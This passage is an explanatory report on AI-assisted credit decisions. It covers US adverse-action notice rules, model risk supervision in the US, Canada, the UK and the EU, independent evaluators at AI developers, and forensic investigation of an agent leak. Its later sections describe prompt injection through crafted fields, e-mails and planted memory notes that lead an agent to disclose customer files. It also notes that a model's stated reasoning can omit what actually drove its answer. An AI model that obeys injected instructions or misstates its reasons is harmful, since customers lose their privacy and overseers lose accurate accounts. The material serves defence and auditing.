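Circular 2023-03 concerned the regulation's sample notice, which has a checklist of common reasons. Appendix C to Regulation B, reproduced by CustomsMobile, states that "proper use" of the form satisfies the duty to give reasons. Guda and colleagues recount that, under the circular, ticking a listed reason was not enough unless it specifically and accurately reflected what the creditor had relied on. If a model had marked an applicant down for where she shops, ticking "insufficient income" would give her a false reason,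 even if the form listed nothing closer.

On 12 May 2025, the Bureau withdrew both circulars (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*) along with dozens of other documents. It gave three reasons in its notice (Federal Register, 2025). The Bureau now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden of compliance. It has less need for guidance because it is cutting back its enforcement. It also sees no strong reliance interest in documents that were generally non-binding. The Bureau objected in general terms that some past guidance departed from the statutes, but it identified no error in either AI circular. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

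The withdrawal removed the Bureau's published reading of the law and made federal enforcement less likely. The duty remains, because the regulation requires specific principal reasons and the commentary requires accuracy. Together, these requirements cover most of what the circulars had spelled out. According to the Federal Register notice, other federal agencies and the states share much of the Bureau's jurisdiction.

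The Bureau then amended Regulation B through a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. The rule largely followed the proposal (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). It removes references to disparate impact, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). Guda and colleagues report that it left the requirement to give specific reasons unchanged.

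The amendments may still affect how useful a notice is. Disparate impact is liability for a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others. If ECOA no longer covers it, an applicant who suspects discrimination needs more evidence of how the lender treated her personally, and the notice is one of the few documents she receives. A notice that names two factors will rarely prove discrimination, but it may show her what to ask about. The change may not last. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the US consumer law centre NCLC, reports a lawsuit in Washington seeking to overturn the rule, and Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading.

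### One refusal and two lists of reasons

Suppose an American lender uses a scorecard with four factors and a pass mark of 180, and rejects an applicant who scores 145. To find the principal reasons for the rejection, the lender can compare her points on each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Maximum | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
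|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 90 | 62 | 12 | 75 | 25 |
| Debt | 40 | 70 | 45 | 5 | 58 | 18 |
| Account age | 30 | 60 | 48 | 18 | 44 | 14 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 35 | 27 | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 145 | 255 | 182 | 37 | 207 | 62 |

Compared with people who just passed, her two largest shortfalls are in account age (18) and payment history (12). Compared with all applicants, the largest are in payment history (25) and debt (18). The lender could therefore send her either of two notices about the same decision, and only the second would mention debt.

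The CFPB commentary, as it stood in August 2026 after the amendments took effect, lists both comparisons as methods that meet the regulation. One uses the average for applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", and the other uses the average for all applicants. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives results substantially similar to either. The two methods differ in their baseline, and the choice of baseline also affects Shapley values. On a scorecard that adds up points, each shortfall from the average equals the size of that factor's Shapley attribution against the same average.

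She needed 35 more points to get the loan, and neither comparison shows how she could have got them. She could have gained up to 40 on payment history, so a score of 85 on that factor would have been enough. Full marks for either debt or account age would have added only 30 points, for a total of 175, and full marks for recent applications would have brought her to only 155. Account age is first on one of the two lists, but improving it alone could not have reversed the decision.

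The lender can reduce the problem by giving three reasons. Both comparisons then produce payment history, debt and account age, though in a different order, and three reasons is within the commentary's advice. The lender could add the counterfactual, which US law does not require, but it would have to translate points back into facts. For example, if a record without late payments in the past two years earned 87 points, the lender could tell her that such a record would have brought her total to 182.

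A European version of the letter might list the four kinds of data, give the values the lender held for her, state that she scored 145 against a pass mark of 180, and end with that sentence about late payments. She could then see whether the record of late payments was correct and how much depended on it.

### What shows that a notice is defective

An applicant who learns that another method would have produced different reasons has not found a defect, provided the lender's own method is acceptable. Nor is a notice defective because it leaves out how a factor counted against her. The faults that matter are these:

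| Fault in the notice | Evidence that shows it |
|---|---|
| It gives only a failed score or "internal policy" | The notice itself |
| It names a factor that the system did not score, such as length of employment | The list of factors in that version of the scorecard |
| It omits a principal reason | The applicant's points, the averages and the method the lender used |
| It gives reasons from the wrong stage | The score, the time of any human review, and the reviewer's notes |
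| It omits a rule that triggered automatic refusal, such as a past bankruptcy | The record of rules applied to the case |
| It blames an incomplete application although the lender had enough data to decide | The file as it stood on the day of the decision |
| It repeats the factors behind a credit bureau's score in place of the lender's own reasons | The bureau's report and the lender's scorecard |

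In the worked refusal, a notice that gave only debt and recent applications as reasons would be defective on either comparison, because payment history is among the top two reasons on both. An examiner could show this by recalculating the score and the shortfalls. The examiner should also check that the averages for people who narrowly passed add up to slightly more than 180, as they do here. A total of 150 would mean the lender had used the wrong group.

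This check is harder with a complex model. The commentary's comparisons require a separate score for each factor, which a neural network does not provide. The lender has to estimate each factor's contribution, and there may be no exact result to compare with its estimates to judge whether they are "substantially similar." The lender should at least show that its chosen reasons pass a faithfulness test on the model it used. If SHAP and LIME produce different principal reasons, the lender should decide which method fits its legal purpose before sending any notices, so that it cannot pick the most convenient reasons case by case.

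An applicant cannot run any of these tests herself, but she may notice that an explanation conflicts with the facts, for example by citing a debt she never had. CK noticed such a conflict when the company whose assessment had cost her the contract gave her a very good rating. In Europe, an applicant can also object if the company sends only a formula, leaves her unable to tell which data it used, or withholds everything as a trade secret without submitting the information to an authority or court.

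### When a language model contributed

A language model may only read an applicant's bank statements and enter the figures into the scorecard. The reasons for the decision still come from the scorecard, but the model may enter a wrong figure. If it reads a €2,000 debt as €20,000, a notice that gives "debt" as a reason names the right factor but doesn't reveal the error. The lender should keep each extracted figure with the passage it came from, so that it can answer a challenge.

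If the model writes a recommendation for a loan officer, the principal reasons for the decision depend on how the officer used it. If she studied the file, she can state her own reasons. If she simply approved the recommendation, sensible reasons she thinks of afterwards won't make the notice accurate, because the outcome depended on what influenced the model. In Europe, such a token review also makes the decision more likely to count as solely automated, in which case the GDPR right applies.

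The hardest case is a model that reads the whole file and decides. The CFPB commentary has rules for factors that a system scores and for factors that a person reviews, but a language model's decision fits neither description well. Copying the model's stated reasoning into the notice could make the notice inaccurate, even if the lender believed it, because in the hint experiments such reasoning often left out what had actually influenced the answer.

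The lender can test a proposed reason by changing that fact in the file and running the same model version again. Because the output varies, the lender needs to run each version of the file many times. Suppose the model refuses the original file in 19 of 20 runs, a copy without the late payments in 3 of 20, and a copy with lower debts in 18 of 20. The late payments are then a well-supported reason for the refusal, but the debts are not, at least on their own. The runs would cost much less than a dispute over a false notice.

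An attack can also make a notice false. The identity-checking system that Guda and colleagues describe gave the model only selected fields from applicants' documents, but an attacker could still reach the model by putting a crafted value in one of those fields. If that value changed the outcome, the lender would give the reasons it believed it had applied, not the real ones. Guda and colleagues conclude that the lender must try to prevent such decisions and also be able to find and correct them afterwards. This is their reading of Regulation B, not a court's, but it follows from the requirement that reasons be accurate. A lender that discovers an attack should therefore also check past refusals.

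When several agents share the work, the reason for a decision may get lost between them. One agent may fetch documents, another assess them and a third combine the results. Guda and colleagues found that they could not tell which document had contributed which factor from records of each model's own calls alone. They also had to record the messages between agents, and none of the agent software they used produced a suitable record of each decision without extra work.

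A lender that keeps the language model out of the decision may still use it to write the letter. The model could then add a plausible reason that played no part in the decision, such as "unstable employment". Software can prevent this by taking the reasons from the scorecard and letting the model change only the wording around them. If the model's only other task is to extract facts for a readable scorecard, the applicant can check everything it contributed by comparing those facts with her own documents.

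## Showing a regulator that a model is fit for use

An applicant can check the facts in her refusal letter to find out whether the lender applied its rules to her correctly. A supervisor also has to judge whether the rules are good, which depends on how the model treats everyone who applies. The supervisor cannot judge that from the refusal letters, even if the file is complete and every letter is accurate.

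### True reasons, unequal results

Suppose one of the model's inputs is how long an applicant has lived at her current address. In one year the model assesses 1,000 people from each of two population groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused mainly for a short time at the address | 100 | 450 |
| Refused mainly for other reasons | 200 | 150 |
| Approved | 700 | 400 |

All 900 refused applicants get a letter naming a factor that lowered their score. A lender could plausibly consider time at an address, since people who move often may have less settled finances. But the model approves 70% of group A and only 40% of group B, and the address factor accounts for the whole gap. If the lender had approved everyone it refused mainly because of their time at an address, 800 people in group A and 850 in group B would have got loans.

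A reviewer who had only the letters would count 550 about addresses and 350 about other things. The letters do not record anyone's group, and people who got a loan receive no letter, so the reviewer could not calculate either group's approval rate. With that information added, the evidence would be a test result rather than a set of explanations. Group membership may be hard to get, though. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask about race on applications for ordinary consumer loans, so a reviewer there may have to estimate it from names and addresses.

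The gap alone does not show that the model is unfit, because a short time at an address may really predict default. The lender cannot tell from its loan records, since it never lent to the people it refused, or from the refusal letters, which would read the same either way. It could find out by lending to a random 200 of the 550. If 8 of them default (4%), and the rate among its usual customers is also 4%, the factor turns away good borrowers, most of them in group B, and gains the lender nothing. If 40 default (20%), the factor does help predict default, and the supervisor has to weigh the lender's smaller losses against the unequal effect. How much the unequal effect counts depends partly on the law, and Regulation B no longer refers to disparate impact.

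### How bank supervisors examine a model

Bank supervisors have the longest experience of this kind of review. From 2011 the main American text was SR 11-7, guidance on "model risk", the risk of loss from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps the main stages of a review, which the lender's scoring model, now a neural network, can illustrate.

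The first stage is design, which should start from a clear statement of purpose, because a model can be sound for one use and unsound for another. If the lender built its model to predict whether a borrower will default within two years, using it to set credit limits requires new analysis. The reviewer also examines the developers' assumptions. The lender trained its model on people it had approved in the past, so it assumed that new applicants resemble them. Developers should then test the model on borrowers outside the training data and on loans from a later period. The second test is harder to pass because economic conditions may have changed.

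The next step is *validation*, which assesses the model's reliability and limits, normally before anyone uses it. Part of validation is checking whether the design makes sense. With a simple scoring formula, a validator can compare each coefficient with what economics would predict, for example that more debt means more risk. A neural network has no coefficients that can be checked this way. When theory is of little practical help, the Federal Reserve suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models".

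The lender might use SHAP across thousands of applicants to see whether its network relies on an input that should not matter. It might also run its old points table on the same applicants and study the cases where the two disagree. Neither check is conclusive, because attributions can be unstable and two models trained on the same faulty records may make the same mistakes. Since the guidance offers these methods as alternatives, a bank could validate a neural network by benchmarking alone and never explain it. It would still have to give each refused applicant specific reasons under US credit law.

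*Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the lender sorts 8,000 loans by the risk its model gave them and waits two years.

| Predicted risk of default | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,000 | 80 | 78 |
| 5% | 3,000 | 150 | 153 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 160 |
| Total | 8,000 | 330 | 391 |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. In the third row, chance would typically move the figure by about 10 in either direction, so an excess of 60 shows that the model underestimates the risk of its riskiest borrowers. SHAP could describe perfectly how the model scored each of those 1,000 people without revealing this fault, because it doesn't compare predictions with outcomes.

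In *monitoring*, the bank repeats such comparisons for as long as it uses the model, and watches for changes in customers, products and markets. If it starts advertising to students, the model may have to score many applicants of a kind that was rare in its data. Defaults take months to appear, so the bank should also track who is applying. When performance drifts, it can adjust the scores by hand, recalibrate the model or rebuild it. Given the table above, it could temporarily treat a predicted risk of 10% as 16%.

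All of these stages need what supervisors call *effective challenge*, which is critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. The Federal Reserve asks for expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to have an effect. Standing is easy to overlook, but a validator who finds the fault in the third row may be ignored if they report to the head of sales. A reviewer can test for this by asking what objections validators have raised and what the bank did about each. A long validation file with no serious objections should worry the reviewer more than a file with several. Internal audit separately checks that this whole process works and does not normally repeat the validation.

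If the lender bought its model, the supplier may refuse to hand over the code or the training data. The Federal Reserve nonetheless advises banks to understand a supplier's design, development data and performance, and to check outcomes themselves. Other supervisors differ on what to do when a bank cannot do this. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, under Japan's guidelines, validation may have to rest on the best information available, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a bank must not consider an outside model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. Few banks could meet the Emirati rule for every system they use. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because outside suppliers had made the models.

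### What SR 26-2 changed

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. According to a footnote, however, supervisors may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe or unsound practices. An examiner who finds that the lender skipped outcomes analysis therefore cannot simply cite the guidance, and has to show that the omission led to a breach of the law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

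The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. A scorecard fitted statistically to past loans is probably a model, while a points table that staff wrote from experience probably isn't, even if the two look identical.

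The change also removed the most explicit American supervisory text on explainability. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, rescinded the agency's handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. Seven months earlier, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the booklet as an example. Under it, banks were to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use, and examiners were to check whether banks considered explainability when rating a model's risk. In SR 26-2, interpretability is one option among several.

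The largest gap concerns newer systems. In a footnote, the agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance. For systems like the lender's e-mail agent, they say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns themselves, especially about agents.

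### What followed for generative systems and agents

The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". By June 2026 examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations without waiting for new guidance, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that by October three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models. The regulators asked, among other things, whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. These questions concern banks' use and control of AI rather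 than explanations of a model's output.

State supervisors put their questions in writing before federal ones did. In September 2026, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so the document could affect more institutions than any federal one, although the largest banks are mostly under federal supervision. Later that month, a group of attorneys general urged Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach of leaving AI agents out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

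The OCC's framework for "super intelligence" followed on 4 November. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that examiners should adjust their work to the stakes of each use and not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the lender's agent leaks customer files, that is an operational and compliance failure like any other.

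Morrison Foerster summarise the framework's sixteen components. Before deployment, a bank may document what an agent is for, what it must not do, who can invoke it, which data it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it. Explainability is one factor in rating the risk of a use, along with how easily the bank could reverse a mistake and how much the agent does by itself. The principles of model risk management "may be instructive", but banks may need to adapt them because agents' outputs vary and suppliers keep updating the underlying models.

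Almost every suggestion is hedged with "may" or "could", so an examiner gets good questions but no fixed standard for judging the answers. The advice on boundaries is probably the most useful part, because testers can check the agent against a written list of forbidden actions. Explaining why the agent wrote a particular e-mail would add little.

The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. Measuring rare events takes far more tests than measuring averages. Suppose the lender sends its agent 300 e-mails with hidden instructions, and the agent resists them all. The true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. At that rate, about ten of every 1,000 such e-mails from attackers would succeed. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the lender would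 need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Even that result would hold only for attacks like those in the test and for the version of the model tested.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada and the UK did not exclude the newer systems. Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its model risk principles for banks in May 2023 and has applied them since May 2024.

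| | US: SR 26-2 | Canada: E-23 | UK: PRA principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | April 2026 | May 2027 | May 2024 |
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Banks with approval to use their own models to calculate capital |
| Generative AI and agents | Excluded | No exclusion | No exclusion |
| Status | No criticism for non-compliance alone | Supervisory expectations | Supervisory expectations |

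The British principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and mitigating model risk. Their definition of a model is wider than the American one because the output may be qualitative, so it clearly includes a language model that writes an assessment of a borrower. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

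The PRA and OSFI differ more in method than in aim on explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the PRA counts a lack of explainability as a source of model complexity, so an opaque model tends to receive closer scrutiny. Banks should also understand a model's merits and limitations and communicate them to its users. In its 2023 draft of E-23, OSFI went further and expected validators to ensure that the people who depend on a model can understand it. This is a demanding requirement for a deep neural network, and how strictly OSFI will interpret the final guideline will become clear only once it takes effect.

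OSFI's Guideline E-23 covers a model's whole life, from the case for building it to its retirement, so a lender that brought OSFI only SHAP charts would address a small part of the guideline. Friesen (2026) described the task more narrowly in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, writing in July that Canadian banks and insurers had under a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

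### Accepting a model that nobody can fully explain

Existing rules for model risk require banks to examine riskier models more closely, and opacity itself raises a model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues remark that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it. If supervisors enforced the rules strictly, banks might have to give up models that predict defaults better than any they can explain.

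Their proposal for the Financial Stability Institute has three steps. A bank should first justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in various scenarios. It should then use several explanation methods, since a single method may not be informative enough. If the model still falls short of the required explainability, the supervisor could grant a waiver, provided that the shortfall is limited and the model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler alternatives.

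A waiver would come with safeguards. The bank, and sometimes outsiders, would frequently test whether the model gives stable and repeatable results. Stronger data governance and human oversight would compensate for the lack of explanation, and automatic circuit breakers would halt the model in extreme conditions. Where a failure could do serious damage, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly. If the model determines how much capital the bank must hold, the paper suggests limiting it to certain kinds of exposure or setting a stricter minimum for its results, so that an error cannot reduce the bank's capital too far.

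The case for allowing a model that lacks an explanation is that customers and banks both gain from accurate predictions. A more accurate model can approve people whom a simpler one would reject, and can turn down people who would fall into arrears. Banning the more accurate model for that reason protects nobody if the simpler one makes more mistakes.

The main objection is that the gain in accuracy may not exist. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues raise this in a footnote, citing a 2023 report by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute which argues that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. Requiring unambiguously better performance is meant to address this, but the requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the lender splits its applicants at random, makes 10,000 loans with each model, and sees 400 defaults under the simple model and 360 under the complex one.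 That is 10% fewer defaults, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. If the complex model had 300 defaults, chance would not be a credible explanation.

A second objection concerns conditions that the test did not include. Someone who understands a model can sometimes predict where it will fail, for example because it relies on house prices continuing to rise. Without that understanding, the bank learns of the weakness when losses appear. Circuit breakers help only if someone has chosen the right trigger beforehand. Human oversight is also weaker, because a loan officer who cannot tell why the model scored an applicant badly has little basis for overruling it. The Swiss supervisor FINMA similarly says that nobody can critically assess results they cannot understand or reproduce.

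Some authorities prefer to restrict the model. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could choose a simpler model where the risks are high or the explanation tools are themselves limited. They could also use the complex model only to test and refine a traditional one. For the lender, that would mean scoring applicants with the points table and sending cases to a loan officer when the neural network's assessment differs sharply from the table's.

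The waiver is easiest to defend where mistakes show up quickly, do little harm and can be reversed, such as when a model flags card payments for a fraud check. It is hardest to defend for long mortgages and for capital, where a model may look excellent for years before the first recession tests it. In consumer lending, a supervisor's waiver also would not release the lender from its duty to give applicants reasons, and no safeguard in the proposal solves this problem.

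### The file the AI Act requires

The AI Act legally requires much of this evidence. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. The documentation must let authorities assess whether the system complies. For credit scoring, the EU has postponed this duty, along with others, to December 2027.

Annex IV lists the contents. For the lender's model, the main ones would be:

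- the purpose of the system, its version, and how it interacts with other software
- its general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people it will assess
- what the model is designed to optimise, and how much its various parameters matter
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
- test procedures, measures of accuracy and possible discriminatory effects, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
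- expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people, with foreseeable unintended outcomes
- the risk management system, and the plan for monitoring the system after sale

These items match the bank supervisor's stages fairly closely, though a bank's file under SR 26-2 doesn't have to include accuracy figures for particular groups. Those figures might show the gap between groups A and B, depending on what the provider measures. If the address factor worked equally badly for everyone, both groups could have the same accuracy but different approval rates. A reviewer should therefore ask for approval and error rates as well as accuracy.

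Article 13 requires a second document, the instructions for use, which is written for the deployer. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and known limits, the circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe any technical means the system has of explaining its output and give the deployer the information it needs to interpret that output. For example, a lender that buys a scoring model should learn from the instructions that the provider never tested it on self-employed applicants. The provider need not give the lender the full technical file, so the lender may have to ask for test results in its contract.

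The Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance, so normally no outside body checks the documentation before a system goes on sale. An authority may not see it until someone complains. For a bank, that authority is usually its financial supervisor, which can also examine the datasets. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance, and only after tests and checks of the documentation have proved insufficient. Trying those first is sensible, because source code shows how developers trained a neural network but not much about how the trained network treats people.

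The file's weakness is that the provider writes it. Signed and dated reports make it harder to invent a test later, but they do not show that the provider reported every test it ran. A provider that tried six versions of a fairness test could report only the one that went well. A supervisor can guard against this by choosing the test set and asking the provider to run the model on it.

### Documenting general-purpose models

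The language model behind the lender's agent comes under separate rules, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires the developer of a *general-purpose model*, one that can perform many different tasks, to document how it trained and tested the model and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. The developer must give a smaller set of information to companies that build systems on the model, so they understand its capabilities and limits. It must also publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

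Developers of models that pose *systemic risk* have further duties. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A code of practice gives developers one way to meet these duties. Its first chapter includes a form that lists the information a developer should share and marks which items go to the AI Office, to national authorities and to companies building on the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think the form partly makes up for how little banks know about the models they rent. It does help, but only to a limited extent, because companies building on the model get less information than the AI Office. The lender would learn what kinds of data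 the developer used and what the model can take as input, but it has no general right to the evaluation results.

Even the full evaluation results might not help the lender much. Evaluations for systemic risk examine, for example, whether a model could assist with a cyberattack or escape its developers' control. They do not measure how often an agent at a particular lender sends a customer's file to the wrong person. That depends on the agent's tools and permissions as well as on the model, so the lender has to test it itself. For some uses, the lender may have no correct answer to compare the output with. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Singapore's monetary authority as saying that such reference answers are hard to find when a bank puts a generative model to new uses, and that established methods for explaining the model's output are lacking.

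Research on model internals has not yet filled the gap. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe work on attribution graphs, which partly trace the steps Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku took from a given prompt to its response. Such a graph is a local explanation, since it covers only that prompt. It might show a reviewer a mechanism worth testing, but fitness for use would still depend on how the model behaves over many prompts.

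### Assessors inside the companies

Two AI developers have recently let outsiders observe their work. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors station inside large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

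OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

Access of this kind could reveal things that a document cannot. A company may state in its technical file that it tested a model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it. An assessor inside the company could check whether the results arrived before managers decided to release the model, whether staff had raised objections, and whether the company left unfavourable tests out of the file. The assessor may also learn about a model that the company uses internally but has not released or documented publicly. An assessor can also ask follow-up questions the same day, while an authority working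 from a file has to know what is missing before it can ask for it.

The limits on publication affect how much outsiders can rely on the results. Readers cannot tell whether a blacked-out passage hides a trade secret or the main finding, so assessors should say whether the redactions changed their conclusions. A delay matters most when the model is about to go on sale, because a warning published after release comes too late for the first customers. The agreed scope can also leave out the area where the problem is, so readers should check each report's scope before they take the lack of any mention of a risk as reassurance.

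These assessors are only partly comparable to bank examiners. Examiners have a legal power to demand a bank's records, and the bank cannot choose who examines it, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and agreed the terms with them. But METR and the others can publish what they find, while American bank examination reports are confidential.

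## Reconstructing a security incident

A security investigator starts from one past event, such as the lender's agent sending out forty customer files, whereas supervisors and assessors judge how a system behaves across many cases. The investigator has to preserve the evidence, build a timeline, and find out whose authority the agent used and what it had read. Only then can they list the possible causes and test them. Regulators may want a first report long before that work ends.

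### Preserving the evidence

The lender should stop the agent without destroying evidence. It can withdraw the agent's access to e-mail and customer files but keep the server running, because a restart would clear the server's memory. Deleting the suspicious e-mail would remove the item the investigator most needs to test.

Some evidence lasts only seconds. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they disappear. The model's internal activity is first, because the next request may overwrite it. The full text assembled for the model, network traffic in transit, and the server's working memory come next. Logs, document stores, and the agent's saved memory last longer, though some keep changing. The model's weights (its trained parameters) and its training data are the most stable.

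Investigators should start with the shortest-lived evidence they can reach. For the lender, this is usually the text and logs its own software saved, because the model's internal activity can normally be recovered only if recording equipment was already running. The weights and training data may explain more, but the model's developer usually keeps them. The lender should therefore ask its supplier on the first day to preserve the exact model version and the supplier's own records of the agent's requests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun offer their procedure as a preliminary framework, and nobody has yet tested it on a set of real investigations.

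Knowing in advance where an agent stores its data also helps investigators. For *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk from before and after each action. Most of the evidence was in one hidden folder: transcripts with the agent's reasoning and tool calls, saved memory, scheduled tasks, credentials, and the current settings with older copies. The older settings could show whether someone had recently widened the agent's access. The runtime logs were in the computer's temporary folder, so an investigator who copied only the hidden folder would miss them.

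### Timeline, authority and everything the model read

The investigator next combines the agent's trace with the records of the mail server, the file server and the system that manages accounts. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that these systems' clocks can disagree. Suppose the agent's log shows that it opened an e-mail attachment at 02:13:30, while the file server shows the first customer file opening at 02:13:10. These times suggest that the agent started on the files before it saw the attachment, which would rule out the attachment as the cause. But if the file server's clock is a minute slow, the file really opened at 02:14:10, after the attachment. The investigator can measure the difference between the clocks by comparing the times that both systems recorded for the same event.

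The investigator next needs to establish who acted, because a log normally names an account, which several programs or people may share. Guda and colleagues found that the agents in their identity-checking system ran on service accounts with far more access than any one task needed, and that access reviews found permissions no role could justify. If the lender's agent shares such an account, an employee's script could send the files under the same account name. The investigator should match every file the server released to a tool call in the agent's trace. A release with no matching call suggests that someone else used the credentials or that the trace is incomplete.

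The investigator also needs the account's permission history to establish what the agent was allowed to do at 02:14 and who had granted that access.

Finally, the investigator recovers everything the model read before it acted, including its standing instructions, e-mails and attachments, retrieved documents, tool descriptions, tool results, and messages from other agents. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, would also record every time an agent reads or writes its saved memory, because an attacker can plant text there well before it takes effect. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which an instruction in saved memory was the main cause of a later disclosure, and the tool calls in between only carried it out. If the lender's agent read a suspicious note from memory, the investigator must find the earlier run that wrote the note and ask the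 same questions about that run.

### Five rival causes

The investigator should write down all the plausible causes before testing any of them, because the first suspicious e-mail can easily end the search.

| Possible cause | What the records might show | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside instruction | Text from outside asking for the files, which the agent read before opening them | Replay the run without that text |
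| Misuse by a user | A request for the files from an employee's or customer's account | Check who controlled the account, and replay without the request |
| Misconfiguration | Settings that permitted or called for the transfer, perhaps after a recent change | Replay with the earlier settings |
| Model error | Ordinary inputs, unchanged settings, and no request for the files | Replay the same inputs many times and see how often the transfer recurs |
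| Altered model | Ordinary inputs, but behaviour unlike that of the approved version | Run the same inputs on a trusted copy and compare the model files |

Several causes can be true at once. An outside instruction may have worked only because a misconfiguration let the agent write to any address.

Logs can quickly rule out some causes. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026), an analyst investigates a complaint about GPT-Researcher, an agent that searches for information and writes reports. The analyst considers three explanations: the language model made something up, someone manipulated the web pages it read, or someone planted false material in its knowledge base. The traces rule out the first two but are too coarse to show where the compromise entered the program, so the analyst follows the data through the source code. That extra work matters for the repair, which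 requires removing one bad file from a collection of hundreds.

Finding a malicious instruction in the log does not by itself show that it caused the agent's actions. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* also describes a run in which a tool returned an injected instruction, but the agent completed the user's original task instead of following it.

Asking a language model to read the transcript and name the cause is quick but unreliable. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that the best method on the Who&When benchmark picked the decisive step only about 14% of the time. Newer models may do better, but they would still infer a cause from a sequence of events. The same paper describes a hypothetical customer-support agent that reads a hidden instruction, decides to issue a refund and then issues it. It would be a mistake to blame the last step, which only carried out an earlier decision.

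### Where the logs stop

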